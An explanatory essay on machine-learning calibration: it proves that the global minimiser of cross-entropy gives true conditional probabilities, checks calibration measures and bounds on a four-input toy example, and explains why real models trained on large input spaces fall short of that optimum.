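# Why minimising cross-entropy yields a calibrated classifier, and when that guarantee needs the global optimum

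## What calibration and cross-entropy mean

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and assigns a probability to each possible label. It is calibrated if those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a weather forecast is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) traces the notion to the literature on forecasting. Calibration matters in machine learning because neural networks also output numbers between 0 and 1, which people read as probabilities.

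Suppose a model gives a diagnosis a probability of 80%. Its developers trained it with cross-entropy, a measure of error that is large when a classifier gives little probability to the true label. Someone using the model has to decide whether to treat the diagnosis as 80% likely.

Many people assume that a classifier is calibrated because it was trained to minimise cross-entropy. An older edition of *Probability calibration*, part of the user guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, said that logistic regression (a simple classifier that scores an input by a weighted sum of its features) is well calibrated by default because it directly optimises this loss. The current edition says only that it is "more likely" to be. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) calls the general belief folklore and points out that it is false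 when stated without conditions. The theorem behind the belief is about the best of all possible functions, and training searches through far fewer.

### Inputs, scores and probabilities

Let x be the input, y the label and f(x) the vector of probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels. When there are only two labels, 0 and 1, a single number is enough, so f(x) means the probability that y = 1. Ideally, the classifier would report the true conditional probability P(y | x), which is the frequency of label y among all cases with input x. We can't observe this probability, because the data contain only outcomes, such as whether it rained.

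Most classifiers first compute a score, the logit, which can be any real number. With two labels, the sigmoid function turns a logit z into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 1.39 becomes 0.8. With n labels the model computes n logits, and the softmax function makes each of them positive and divides by the total:

probability of label k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

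The two functions guarantee only that their outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, not that they match frequencies.

A toy example with four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, makes the rest easier to check by hand. Label 1 occurs with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Here are five predictors for it.

| Predictor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
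| Coarse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mixed | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

### Cross-entropy and proper losses

The loss on a single case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the label that occurred. For two labels and a prediction q that is

ℓ(y, q) = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

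Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, is measured here in nats. The loss on an example is 0.22 nats if the classifier gave probability 0.8 to the label that occurred, 1.61 if it gave 0.2, and 3.00 if it gave 0.05.

Averaging it over every case the world might produce gives the population loss, and averaging it over the n cases in the training sample gives the training loss:

population loss: L(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))]

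training loss: (1/n) · [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Developers care about the population loss but can compute only the training loss. The global optimum is the lowest population loss over all functions of the input, including functions that no actual model could express.

Now fix one input whose true probability is p, and suppose the classifier predicts q. The expected loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

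−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Setting q = p gives the entropy of the label, the loss that remains even for a perfect forecaster because the outcome is uncertain:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Whatever the classifier loses beyond that is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the price of predicting q when the truth is p:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

So cross-entropy is entropy plus divergence. On input A, the coarse predictor gives 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9. Its expected loss there is 0.362 nats, of which 0.325 is entropy and 0.037 is divergence. The divergence caused by an error of a given size also depends on the true probability p. For predictions near p, the divergence has curvature 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, a standard result restated in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026). Predicting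 0.55 when the true probability is 0.5 adds about 0.005 nats, while predicting 0.95 when it is 0.9 adds about 0.021, four times as much for an error of the same size.

The divergence is zero only when q = p, and this makes cross-entropy a strictly proper loss. A loss is proper if no prediction q does better in expectation than the true p:

E[ℓ(y, p)] ≤ E[ℓ(y, q)] for every q, when y = 1 with probability p

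A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected loss is lowest only when the forecast q equals the true probability p. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way of scoring forecasts that forecasters couldn't exploit by misreporting their beliefs. He proposed the squared error (q − y)², which is strictly proper. The absolute error |q − y| isn't proper. If an event has an 80% chance, the expected absolute error is 0.8 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% does best by forecasting 100%.

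### Three claims about a model's probabilities

A person who says that a classifier's probabilities are right could mean any of the following:

1. Correct for every input: f(x) = P(y | x).
2. Calibrated: P(y | f(x)) = f(x). Among all cases that receive the same prediction, the labels occur with the predicted frequencies.
3. Confidence calibrated: among the cases whose most probable label gets probability c, that label is right a fraction c of the time.

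A classifier that predicts the true probability of label 1 for every input is calibrated. Every input that receives the prediction v has true probability v, so the frequency of label 1 among those inputs is also v.

A calibrated predictor need not give the true probabilities, as the coarse predictor shows. It gives 0.8 to both A and B, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. These average 0.8, so the prediction matches the frequency in the group but is wrong for both members. The same happens with C and D at 0.2. The constant predictor puts every input in one group and predicts the group's average, 0.5. It is therefore calibrated, but its prediction gives no information about any particular input.

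*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the general method for constructing a calibrated classifier, which is to choose any function h of the input and predict the frequency of each label given h(x). If h takes a different value for each of the four inputs, this gives the true probabilities. If h shows only whether the input is A or B, it gives the coarse predictor, and if h is constant, it gives the constant predictor. A classification problem typically has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, and two of them can disagree about the same case. As Gopalan and Hu note, one calibrated forecaster may predict a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%, because each averages over a different set of days.

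Calibration lets a person act on the predicted probability as it stands. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the forecast gives the true probabilities, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. The same rule is best when the forecast is merely calibrated, provided the person has no other information.

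The overconfident predictor fails this test. It gives 0.95 to A and B, where label 1 occurs 80% of the time, and 0.05 to C and D, where it occurs 20% of the time. The mixed predictor also fails. Its four outputs are all different, so each input forms its own group, and errors on different inputs cannot cancel. Such a predictor is calibrated exactly when every output is the true probability for its input, and 0.95, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 are not the true probabilities.

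Accuracy would not reveal these differences, because picking the more probable label is right 80% of the time whether the probabilities are the true ones or come from the coarse, the overconfident or the mixed predictor.

Calibration in turn implies confidence calibration. f(x) determines both the top label and its probability, so all inputs with the same f(x) share both. When the classifier is calibrated, the top label is correct at the stated rate within each such group. Pooling the groups with confidence c therefore gives an accuracy of c. Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers*, derive the same implication for the second most probable label, the third and so on.

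The converse also fails here, even with only two labels. Suppose a sixth predictor gives A, B, C and D the values 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its confidence is 0.8 on both A, where the top label is 1, and C, where the top label is 0. Those labels are right 90% and 70% of the time, which averages to 80%. On B and D the predictions are exactly right. The predictor is therefore confidence calibrated, yet where it predicts 0.8 the frequency is 0.9, and where it predicts 0.2 the frequency is 0.3. Vaicenavicius and colleagues state that the two notions coincide for two labels, and Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, make a similar remark. This example shows that the two notions differ, because confidence calibration pools a prediction of 0.8 with a prediction of 0.2, and the errors can cancel.

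With more labels, errors in confidence have more ways to cancel out in the average. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, imagine two equally common kinds of patient, each told with confidence 0.6 that they have a certain disease. The diagnosis is right for 20% of one kind and 100% of the other, so the average accuracy of 60% matches the confidence but is wrong for both kinds. They found a milder version in a real image classifier, a ResNet-50 that sorts small photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of about 0.55. But within that range, accuracy was about 20% when the network predicted one particular class and about 90% when it predicted another.

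Many papers report only confidence calibration and call it calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), an influential study, defines "perfect calibration" as confidence calibration.

### Measuring miscalibration

The usual plot of calibration, the reliability diagram, groups predictions into bins, say ten of equal width, and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction there. A calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal. The overconfident predictor gives one point below the diagonal, where the prediction is 0.95 and the frequency is 0.8, and one above it, where the prediction is 0.05 and the frequency is 0.2.

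Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number, the average distance between prediction and frequency:

ECE(f) = E[ |P(y = 1 | f(x)) − f(x)| ]

For the overconfident predictor this is 0.15. For the mixed one it is the average of 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, or 0.075. A real model may never give the same output twice, so there may be no group of cases in which to count frequencies, and people compute a binned version instead. They take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency within each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. For classifiers with many labels, people usually bin the confidence and compare it with accuracy.

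Both versions of ECE can change sharply when the predictions barely change. Changing the constant prediction from 0.5 to 0.501 on A and B and 0.499 on C and D splits one group into two, with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, and raises the ECE from 0 to 0.299. For binned ECE, the effect depends on where the bin edges fall. Ten equal bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two predictions and again gives 0.299. With fifteen bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin, which runs from 0.467 to 0.533, and the binned ECE is 0. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example with two inputs, where the binned ECE is either 0 or nearly 0.5 depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

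How much this matters for real models is less clear. Błasiok and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated. But *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared binned ECE with a continuous variant on pretrained image classifiers, and in these initial experiments the two stayed close. An ECE figure reported without its binning therefore deserves some suspicion, but the published figures are probably not worthless.

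Smooth calibration error avoids the jump by construction. It looks for a function η of the prediction that correlates as strongly as possible with the errors:

smCE(f) = largest value of E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))]

The function η must stay between −1 and 1 and must not change faster than the prediction does, so |η(u) − η(v)| ≤ |u − v|. Gopalan and Hu prove that the formula would give exactly the ECE if η could be any function between −1 and 1. Such a function can jump from −1 to 1 between 0.499 and 0.501, which produces the 0.299. With the limit on its rate of change, η can change by only 0.002 over the same interval, and the nudged predictor has a smooth calibration error of about 0.0003.

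The table gives these measures for the five predictors, with the population loss beside them.

| Predictor | Calibrated | ECE | Smooth calibration error | Population loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.468 |
| Coarse | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Constant | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | no | 0.15 | 0.068 | 0.640 |
| Mixed | no | 0.075 | 0.026 | 0.492 |

A lower cross-entropy in the last column does not imply better calibration. The mixed predictor is miscalibrated but has a lower cross-entropy than the coarse one, and even the overconfident predictor has a lower cross-entropy than the constant one. This happens because a proper loss depends on both calibration and the ability to tell inputs apart, as the scikit-learn guide also explains. The mixed predictor separates A from B and D from C, which lowers its loss by more than its miscalibration raises it. Only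 the true probabilities, with a cross-entropy of 0.468, cannot be improved in either respect.

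## The proof that the global optimum of cross-entropy is calibrated

Among all functions of the input, the one with the lowest population cross-entropy gives every label its true conditional probability given the input, so it is calibrated.

An example from Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, makes the result plausible. A hundred patients have the same symptom, and 90 of them have a disease. A model given only the symptom must assign all hundred the same probability q of disease, so its total loss is −90 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q). This is 69.3 nats at q = 0.5, 47.0 at q = 0.99 and 32.5 at q = 0.9, which is the minimum. Although every label is 0 or 1, the best prediction is neither, because predictions near 1 incur a large loss on the ten healthy patients.

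### The proof

Let pₖ be the true conditional probability of label k at some input x, and fₖ the probability that the classifier gives it. Label k occurs with probability pₖ and adds a loss of −ln fₖ when it does, so the expected loss at x is −Σ pₖ ln fₖ. Since −ln fₖ equals −ln pₖ + ln(pₖ/fₖ), this sum splits in two:

−Σ pₖ ln fₖ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/fₖ)

On the right are the entropy of the label and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now for any number of labels. Averaging over all inputs gives the population loss:

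L(f) = E[H(p(x))] + E[KL(p(x), f(x))]

The classifier appears only in the divergence. The entropy stays the same whatever the classifier does.

Gibbs' inequality says that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It follows from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = fₖ/pₖ and sum over the labels that can occur at x, meaning those with pₖ > 0:

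−KL(p, f) = Σ pₖ ln(fₖ/pₖ) ≤ Σ pₖ(fₖ/pₖ − 1) = Σ fₖ − 1 ≤ 0

The final step holds because the classifier's outputs are non-negative and sum to 1, which the softmax guarantees. If the divergence is zero, every ratio fₖ/pₖ in the sum must be 1. The classifier therefore assigns the true probability to every label that can occur, and since these probabilities sum to 1, it assigns zero to the others.

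So the average divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero when f(x) = P(y | x). This function is a candidate because the minimisation is over all functions of the input. The lowest possible population loss is therefore the average entropy, E[H(p(x))]. Any other function that reaches it must equal P(y | x) "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except perhaps on a set of inputs with total probability zero. The exception is unavoidable because predictions on such a set don't affect the loss.

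Calibration now follows, because at the optimum all inputs that receive the prediction v also have the true probability v. With two labels:

P(y = 1 | f(x) = v) = E[P(y = 1 | x) | f(x) = v] = E[f(x) | f(x) = v] = v

With more labels, v is a vector and the same line holds for each label. The proof shows that the classifier's probabilities are correct for every input, which is much stronger than calibration and implies it.

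### Where the assumptions enter

The proof starts from the population loss, which gives label k the weight P(y = k | x). The training loss instead uses the label's frequency among training examples with input x. Miller and colleagues state that the probabilities in their paper are relative frequencies in the training set. For a hundred patients with the same symptom, the difference is small. But a particular photograph usually occurs only once, so its recorded label has frequency 1, and the function with the lowest training loss gives that label a probability of 1. The theorem still holds for the training sample, but calibration there is little evidence of calibration on new photographs.

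The proof also needs every function of the input to be available, because it compares the classifier with P(y | x) itself. A derivation in Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, makes this easier to see. Bishop allows the network to be very flexible and minimises the loss by functional differentiation, which means treating the prediction at each input as a separate variable. With two labels, the derivative of the expected loss at one input with respect to the prediction q is

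(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

This is zero only at q = p. But setting it to zero at every input is valid only if the prediction at A can change while the prediction at B stays fixed. This may not be possible in a model whose parameters affect all its predictions at once.

Training must also reach the minimum. If it stops early, some divergence remains, and the proof doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low. A classifier with a sigmoid output can't reach the minimum at an input where the label is certain. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1, so the loss approaches its lowest value as the logit grows but never reaches it.

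Finally, the training labels must come from the same distribution as the cases on which the classifier will be used. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, list correct class frequencies in the training data as a condition, along with enough data and a complex enough network. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a clinic's patients, but the developers train on equal numbers of sick and healthy people. For a record that is equally common among the sick and the healthy, the optimal classifier predicts a 0.5 probability of disease, which is correct in the training distribution, but the true probability in the clinic is 0.1. Richard and Lippmann point out that one can correct for this difference when the class frequencies are known, in this case by dividing the predicted odds by 9.

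The global optimum is right for every input, so it stays calibrated when the mixture of inputs changes, as long as P(y | x) stays the same. A classifier that is calibrated but not optimal can lose its calibration. The coarse predictor gives 0.8 to both A and B, but if A became three times as common as B, the frequency in that group would rise to 0.85.

### Lower loss with worse calibration

In the four-input example, the entropy of the label is 0.325 nats on A and D and 0.611 nats on B and C, with an average of 0.468. Every predictor's loss is this average plus its average divergence from the true label probabilities, so no function of the input can have a loss below 0.468.

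| Predictor | Divergence on A and D | Divergence on B and C | Average divergence | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.468 |
| Mixed | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.492 |
| Coarse | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.500 |
| Overconfident | 0.021 | 0.324 | 0.172 | 0.640 |
| Constant | 0.368 | 0.082 | 0.225 | 0.693 |

The mixed predictor's advantage over the coarse one comes from A and D, since the two give the same predictions on B and C. On A, where the true probability is 0.9, the mixed predictor gives 0.95, which is closer than the coarse predictor's 0.8. The mixed predictor's errors are smaller in total, but unlike the coarse predictor's, they never cancel.

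A developer choosing between these two predictors by cross-entropy would therefore pick the miscalibrated one. Something similar can happen in real training. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case in which logistic regression could predict a constant 0.5, which is calibrated, but minimising cross-entropy moves it away from that prediction. The theorem guarantees calibration at the lowest point of the loss over all functions, but it doesn't guarantee that calibration improves as the loss falls.

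### How close to the optimum is close enough

No trained model sits exactly at the optimum, so the theorem would be of little use without an approximate version. With two labels there is a simple one. If the excess loss e is the population loss minus its lowest possible value, then

ECE(f) ≤ √(e/2)

The main ingredient is Pinsker's inequality, which for two labels says that (p − q)² ≤ KL(p, q)/2. To prove it, hold p fixed and look at the difference KL(p, q) − 2(p − q)². It is zero at q = p, and its derivative with respect to q is

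(q − p) · (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4)

Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the bracket on the right is never negative. The difference therefore never decreases as q moves away from p in either direction, so it is never below zero.

The rest is a chain of three inequalities, in which p(x) is the true probability of label 1:

ECE(f) ≤ E[|p(x) − f(x)|] ≤ E[√(KL(p(x), f(x))/2)] ≤ √(e/2)

Averaging over inputs with equal predictions can cancel errors but can't increase them, so ECE is at most the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance at each input by a constant times the square root of the divergence. The last step holds because the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average divergence is exactly e by the split of the loss above.

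Here is the bound for the four imperfect predictors.

| Predictor | Excess loss e | √(e/2) | Average distance from the truth | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.024 | 0.110 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Coarse | 0.032 | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.172 | 0.293 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Constant | 0.225 | 0.336 | 0.300 | 0 |

A small excess loss guarantees a small calibration error, but when the excess loss is large, the calibration error can be anywhere from zero to the bound. For example, the constant predictor has the largest excess loss in the table and is calibrated.

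The bound guarantees an ECE of at most 0.05 only if the loss is within 0.005 nats of the optimum, and an ECE of at most 0.01 only if it is within 0.0002 nats. The bound can't be tightened much in general, because a classifier that predicts 0.55 for a fair coin has an excess loss of 0.00503 nats, which gives a bound of 0.0501, and its actual ECE is 0.05.

The larger problem in practice is that nobody knows the optimal loss. A developer can estimate a model's loss on new data, but the average entropy of the labels depends on their unknown true probabilities. All the developer knows in advance is that entropy isn't negative, so the excess loss can't be larger than the loss itself, and ECE is at most √(L(f)/2). For a classifier with a population loss of 0.02 nats, this bound is 0.1. For the mixed predictor, with its loss of 0.492, it is 0.496, which guarantees little. The bound is useful only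 when the labels are nearly certain and the classifier gets nearly all of them right.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a related bound for groups of people, such as men and women. Their calibration gap compares each prediction with the frequency of the label among people in the same group who receive the same prediction. They show that the average gap is at most 4√(e′/2) for cross-entropy in nats (the constant in their paper fits a loss in bits). The excess e′ is measured against the true probability given both the input and the group, even if the classifier can't see the group, which is a stronger benchmark than before. The factor of 4 is there because the bound also covers the sufficiency gap, which measures how much group membership adds to what the prediction reveals about the label. For the calibration gap alone,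 the three-step chain above works without the 4 after sorting cases by both prediction and group.

Liu and colleagues also show that the square root is necessary. They construct squared-error problems in which a model fitted to n examples has an excess loss of order 1/n but a calibration gap of at least order 1/√n. With a hundred times more data, the excess loss becomes a hundred times smaller, but the gap only ten times smaller.

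In their experiments, Liu and colleagues trained logistic regression on census data about 48,842 people to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The predictions were close to calibrated for gender and race, and only slightly less so when the model wasn't given the group. The test loss and the sufficiency gap both fell as the number of training examples grew, and both rose when features were removed. This is evidence for the direction of the relationship between loss and gap, but it can't test the bound itself because, as they acknowledge, one generally can't tell from data how far a classifier is from the optimum.

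### Which other losses share the property

Nothing in the theorem is special to the logarithm. With squared error, the expected loss at an input is

E[(y − q)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Squared error also splits into a part that the classifier can't change and a part that is zero only at q = p, so the rest of the proof still holds. Under squared error, the population losses of the five predictors are 0.150 for the truth, 0.156 for the mixed predictor, 0.160 for the coarse, 0.183 for the overconfident and 0.250 for the constant. The order is the same as under cross-entropy, so the mixed predictor's advantage over the coarse one isn't specific to cross-entropy.

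Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, restate a general test from 1966. For a differentiable proper loss, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the prediction q has the form (q − p) · w(q), where the weight w(q) is never negative. The weight is constant for squared error and 1/(q(1 − q)) for cross-entropy, as in the derivative above. Both weights are positive everywhere, so the expected loss falls as q approaches p from either side and has a unique minimum at q = p.

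In the umbrella example, the threshold for carrying an umbrella was a 10% chance of rain, but other people have other thresholds. By a theorem of Schervish that Reid and Williamson restate, a proper loss (scaled so that a perfect prediction has zero loss) is a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions, where w(c) is the weight on threshold c. On a day when it rains, only people whose threshold c is above the forecast q leave the umbrella at home, and each of them loses 1 − c (0.9 for the 10% threshold). Cross-entropy has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so adding up these losses means integrating 1/c from q to 1, which gives −ln q, the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy puts some weight on every threshold, so any wrong probability raises the expected loss of somebody who relies on it.

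Classification error puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5. If the true probability is 0.8, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to the label 1, which is wrong 20% of the time. Predicting the true probability does as well as any other prediction, so the loss is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because a model can minimise it by outputting any number on the correct side of 0.5.

Some popular modifications of cross-entropy aren't proper at all. Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 by softer values, such as 0.05 and 0.95, before computing the loss. At an input with true probability p, the average softened label is 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.9p. The expected loss is therefore

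−(0.05 + 0.9p) ln q − (0.95 − 0.9p) ln(1 − q)

This is an ordinary cross-entropy with 0.05 + 0.9p in place of p, so by Gibbs' inequality it is minimised at q = 0.05 + 0.9p. At the global optimum, the classifier predicts 0.86 for an input whose true probability is 0.9.

Focal loss, common in object detection, multiplies the cross-entropy on each case by a power of the probability that the classifier gave to the wrong labels, so that easy cases count for less. With the power 2 and two labels, it equals −(1 − q)² ln q when y = 1 and −q² ln(1 − q) when y = 0. When p = 0.9, its expected value is lowest at q = 0.69. Miller and colleagues mention the fourth power of the error, (y − q)⁴, as another loss whose minimum is not at the true probability. For their hundred patients, 90 of whom have the disease, it is lowest when the cube of the odds q/(1 − q) equals 9, which gives q = 0.68.

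| Loss | Best prediction when p = 0.9 | Best prediction when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Squared error | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Cross-entropy with smoothed labels | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Focal loss, power 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Fourth power of the error | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Classification error | anything above 0.5 | anything above 0.5 |

Smoothed labels, focal loss and fourth-power loss all give predictions too close to 0.5 at the optimum. They may still be useful in practice, because a network that would otherwise be overconfident may benefit from having its predictions moved towards 0.5. The theorem doesn't establish whether it does, since the calculation concerns only the optimum.

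### Where the theorem comes from

Statisticians had the essential part of the proof decades before anyone trained a neural network with cross-entropy. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the logarithmic score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, two years after Brier's squared error. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the general idea of a proper score to the same paper, and think that Winkler and Murphy coined the term in 1968.

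Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of a result on proper scores from Leonard Savage's 1971 paper. In terms of losses, a loss is strictly proper exactly when the expected loss of an honest forecast is a strictly concave function of the true probabilities and the expected loss of any other forecast is given by a tangent to that function. For the logarithmic score, the function is Shannon's entropy, and the distance between the tangent and the curve is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The split into entropy and divergence at the start of the proof is therefore one case of a split that every proper loss has.

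This literature is largely about people or institutions that issue forecasts. Applying it to a classifier requires averaging over inputs and letting the forecast be any function of them. According to Richard and Lippmann, Duda and Hart had done this for squared error and two classes by 1973, and several papers derived it again around 1990. Richard and Lippmann wrote their own paper because they found the relationship "poorly understood". Researchers often assumed that an output should be near 0 or 1 and took a value in between as a sign that the network needed more training, when it might only mean that the classes overlap.

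They credit the proof for cross-entropy to Hampshire and Perlmutter (1990) and add a short proof of their own. Their "cross-entropy" treats each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction, and they call the loss now usually used with a softmax "normalized likelihood". They also tested the theory in simulations with a single continuous input and known probabilities. Networks with 24 hidden units estimated the probabilities accurately, and the estimates got worse with smaller networks or less training data. A single input is about the easiest case, so the simulations support the theorem under conditions close to its assumptions.

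Miller and colleagues then worked out in 1993 which losses have the property, and found that squared error and cross-entropy are two of the simplest. Bishop's 1994 report, which Rahimi and colleagues cite for the theorem, is mainly about predicting continuous quantities and covers the result in a few preliminary pages. It derives the result in the limit of infinite data, in detail for squared error and in a few lines for cross-entropy. Rahimi and colleagues note that Bishop gives the idea of the proof without stating a theorem, and they supply a formal statement. They add that if training always reached the minimum over all functions, research into different network architectures would be largely superfluous.

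## Why training on a large input space stops short of the global optimum

With only four inputs, A, B, C and D, a developer can get as close to the global optimum as the data allow by recording in a table how often label 1 occurred with each input, then predicting that frequency. No function of the input has a lower training loss, and the frequencies approach the true probabilities as the sample grows.

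How quickly they do so depends on the number of examples per row. If an input with true probability p occurs m times, the observed frequency typically misses p by about

√(p(1 − p)/m)

which is its standard error. With 100 examples, this is 0.03 for input A, where p = 0.9, and at most 0.05 for any input. Cutting the worst case to 0.01 takes 2,500 examples per row, or 10,000 for the whole table.

For a prediction q near p, the divergence is about (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). With m examples per row, the average of (p − q)² is p(1 − p)/m, so the excess loss is about 1/(2m), whatever the value of p. This ignores the rare row in which only one label occurred, which would predict 0 or 1 and risk an infinite loss. A hundred examples per row therefore bring the table within 0.005 nats of the optimum, where the square-root bound guarantees an ECE of at most 0.05.

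A large input space has too many possible inputs for a training set to contain many examples of each. A patient record with 20 yes-or-no answers has about a million possible values, so a hundred examples of each would take about 105 million patients. With 30 answers it would take 107 billion, more than ten times the world's population. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible levels each, which gives 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7398. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Most of the possible images look like noise, but even among recognisable photographs an exact repeat is almost always a copy.

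Long text inputs also rarely repeat. Izzo (2026) notes in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that a string of 20 or more tokens (words or pieces of words) rarely occurs twice in a training corpus, and that the exceptions tend to be parts of longer duplicated passages. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) likewise reports that, for programs, the text before the next token is unique in the vast majority of training cases.

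### One example per input

When every input occurs only once, each frequency in the table is 0 or 1. Suppose there are two possible labels and annotators mislabel 20% of the images at random. The table has zero training loss, but the label it predicts with certainty is correct for only 80% of the images. If annotators with the same error rate labelled the images again, the new labels would match the table only 68% of the time, because both labels would be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%.

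The global optimum would give the correct label a probability of 0.8, for a population loss of 0.50 nats. The table has an infinite population loss because it gives probability 0 to labels that occur. If it gave its stored labels a probability of 0.999 instead of 1, the loss would be finite, but at 2.21 nats it would still be more than three times the loss from always predicting 0.5.

The table has no row for an image outside the training set. Any function that matches the table on the training images has a training loss of zero, whatever it predicts elsewhere. A real network's predictions on new images therefore depend on its architecture and how its developers trained it, as well as on the loss.

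If training always reached the global optimum, every architecture would compute the same function, P(y | x), and developers could pick the one that needs the least compute. Rahimi and colleagues therefore call architecture research largely superfluous in that case. In practice, different architectures reach different losses on the same task, and when two networks have different population losses, at most one can be at the global optimum. According to Rahimi and colleagues, a network would need both enough capacity to express the optimal function and training that finds it.

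Izzo measured how closely language models match the next-token frequencies in their own training text. The models were the Pythia series, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. For each string, Izzo calculated the total variation distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the frequencies in the corpus. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Almost all the strings in a random sample would have occurred only once, so Izzo drew strings evenly from groups of different lengths and frequencies. The match was almost perfect for only 20% of the sampled strings.

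The best matches included boilerplate code and markup that occurs millions of times and nearly always continues in the same way. One of the worst was "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", which occurs only once, so the table assigns a probability of 1 to the word that followed. The largest model spread its probability over hundreds of tokens, and the distance was 1.00. The model is far from the minimum of the training loss here, but this probably makes it a better model, since many other words could have followed.

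The models also fall short on frequent strings, where data are plentiful. One fragment of Java code occurs 14,151 times, just before a name that the programmer is free to choose, and the largest model's distance from the table was still 0.79. With that many examples, sampling error can explain only a small part of the distance. Among frequent strings, the distance tended to be larger where the next token was more uncertain (the rank correlation was 0.81 for the largest model).

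### Functions that the model cannot express

A model may be unable to represent P(y | x) at all. Suppose the input consists of two yes-or-no features, all four combinations are equally common, and label 1 has probability 0.9 when the features differ and 0.1 when they are the same. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature, and here neither feature tells it anything on its own. Its best prediction is 0.5 for every input, with a loss of 0.693 nats, while the global optimum has a loss of 0.325. More data wouldn't help. (The constant prediction happens to be calibrated, and the best model of a restricted class often keeps part of the guarantee.)

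Large neural networks can express far more functions than logistic regression, but still not every function. A language model computes its logits from an internal vector with far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the vector has 2,560 entries, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The logits for different inputs can therefore vary in at most 2,560 independent directions, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

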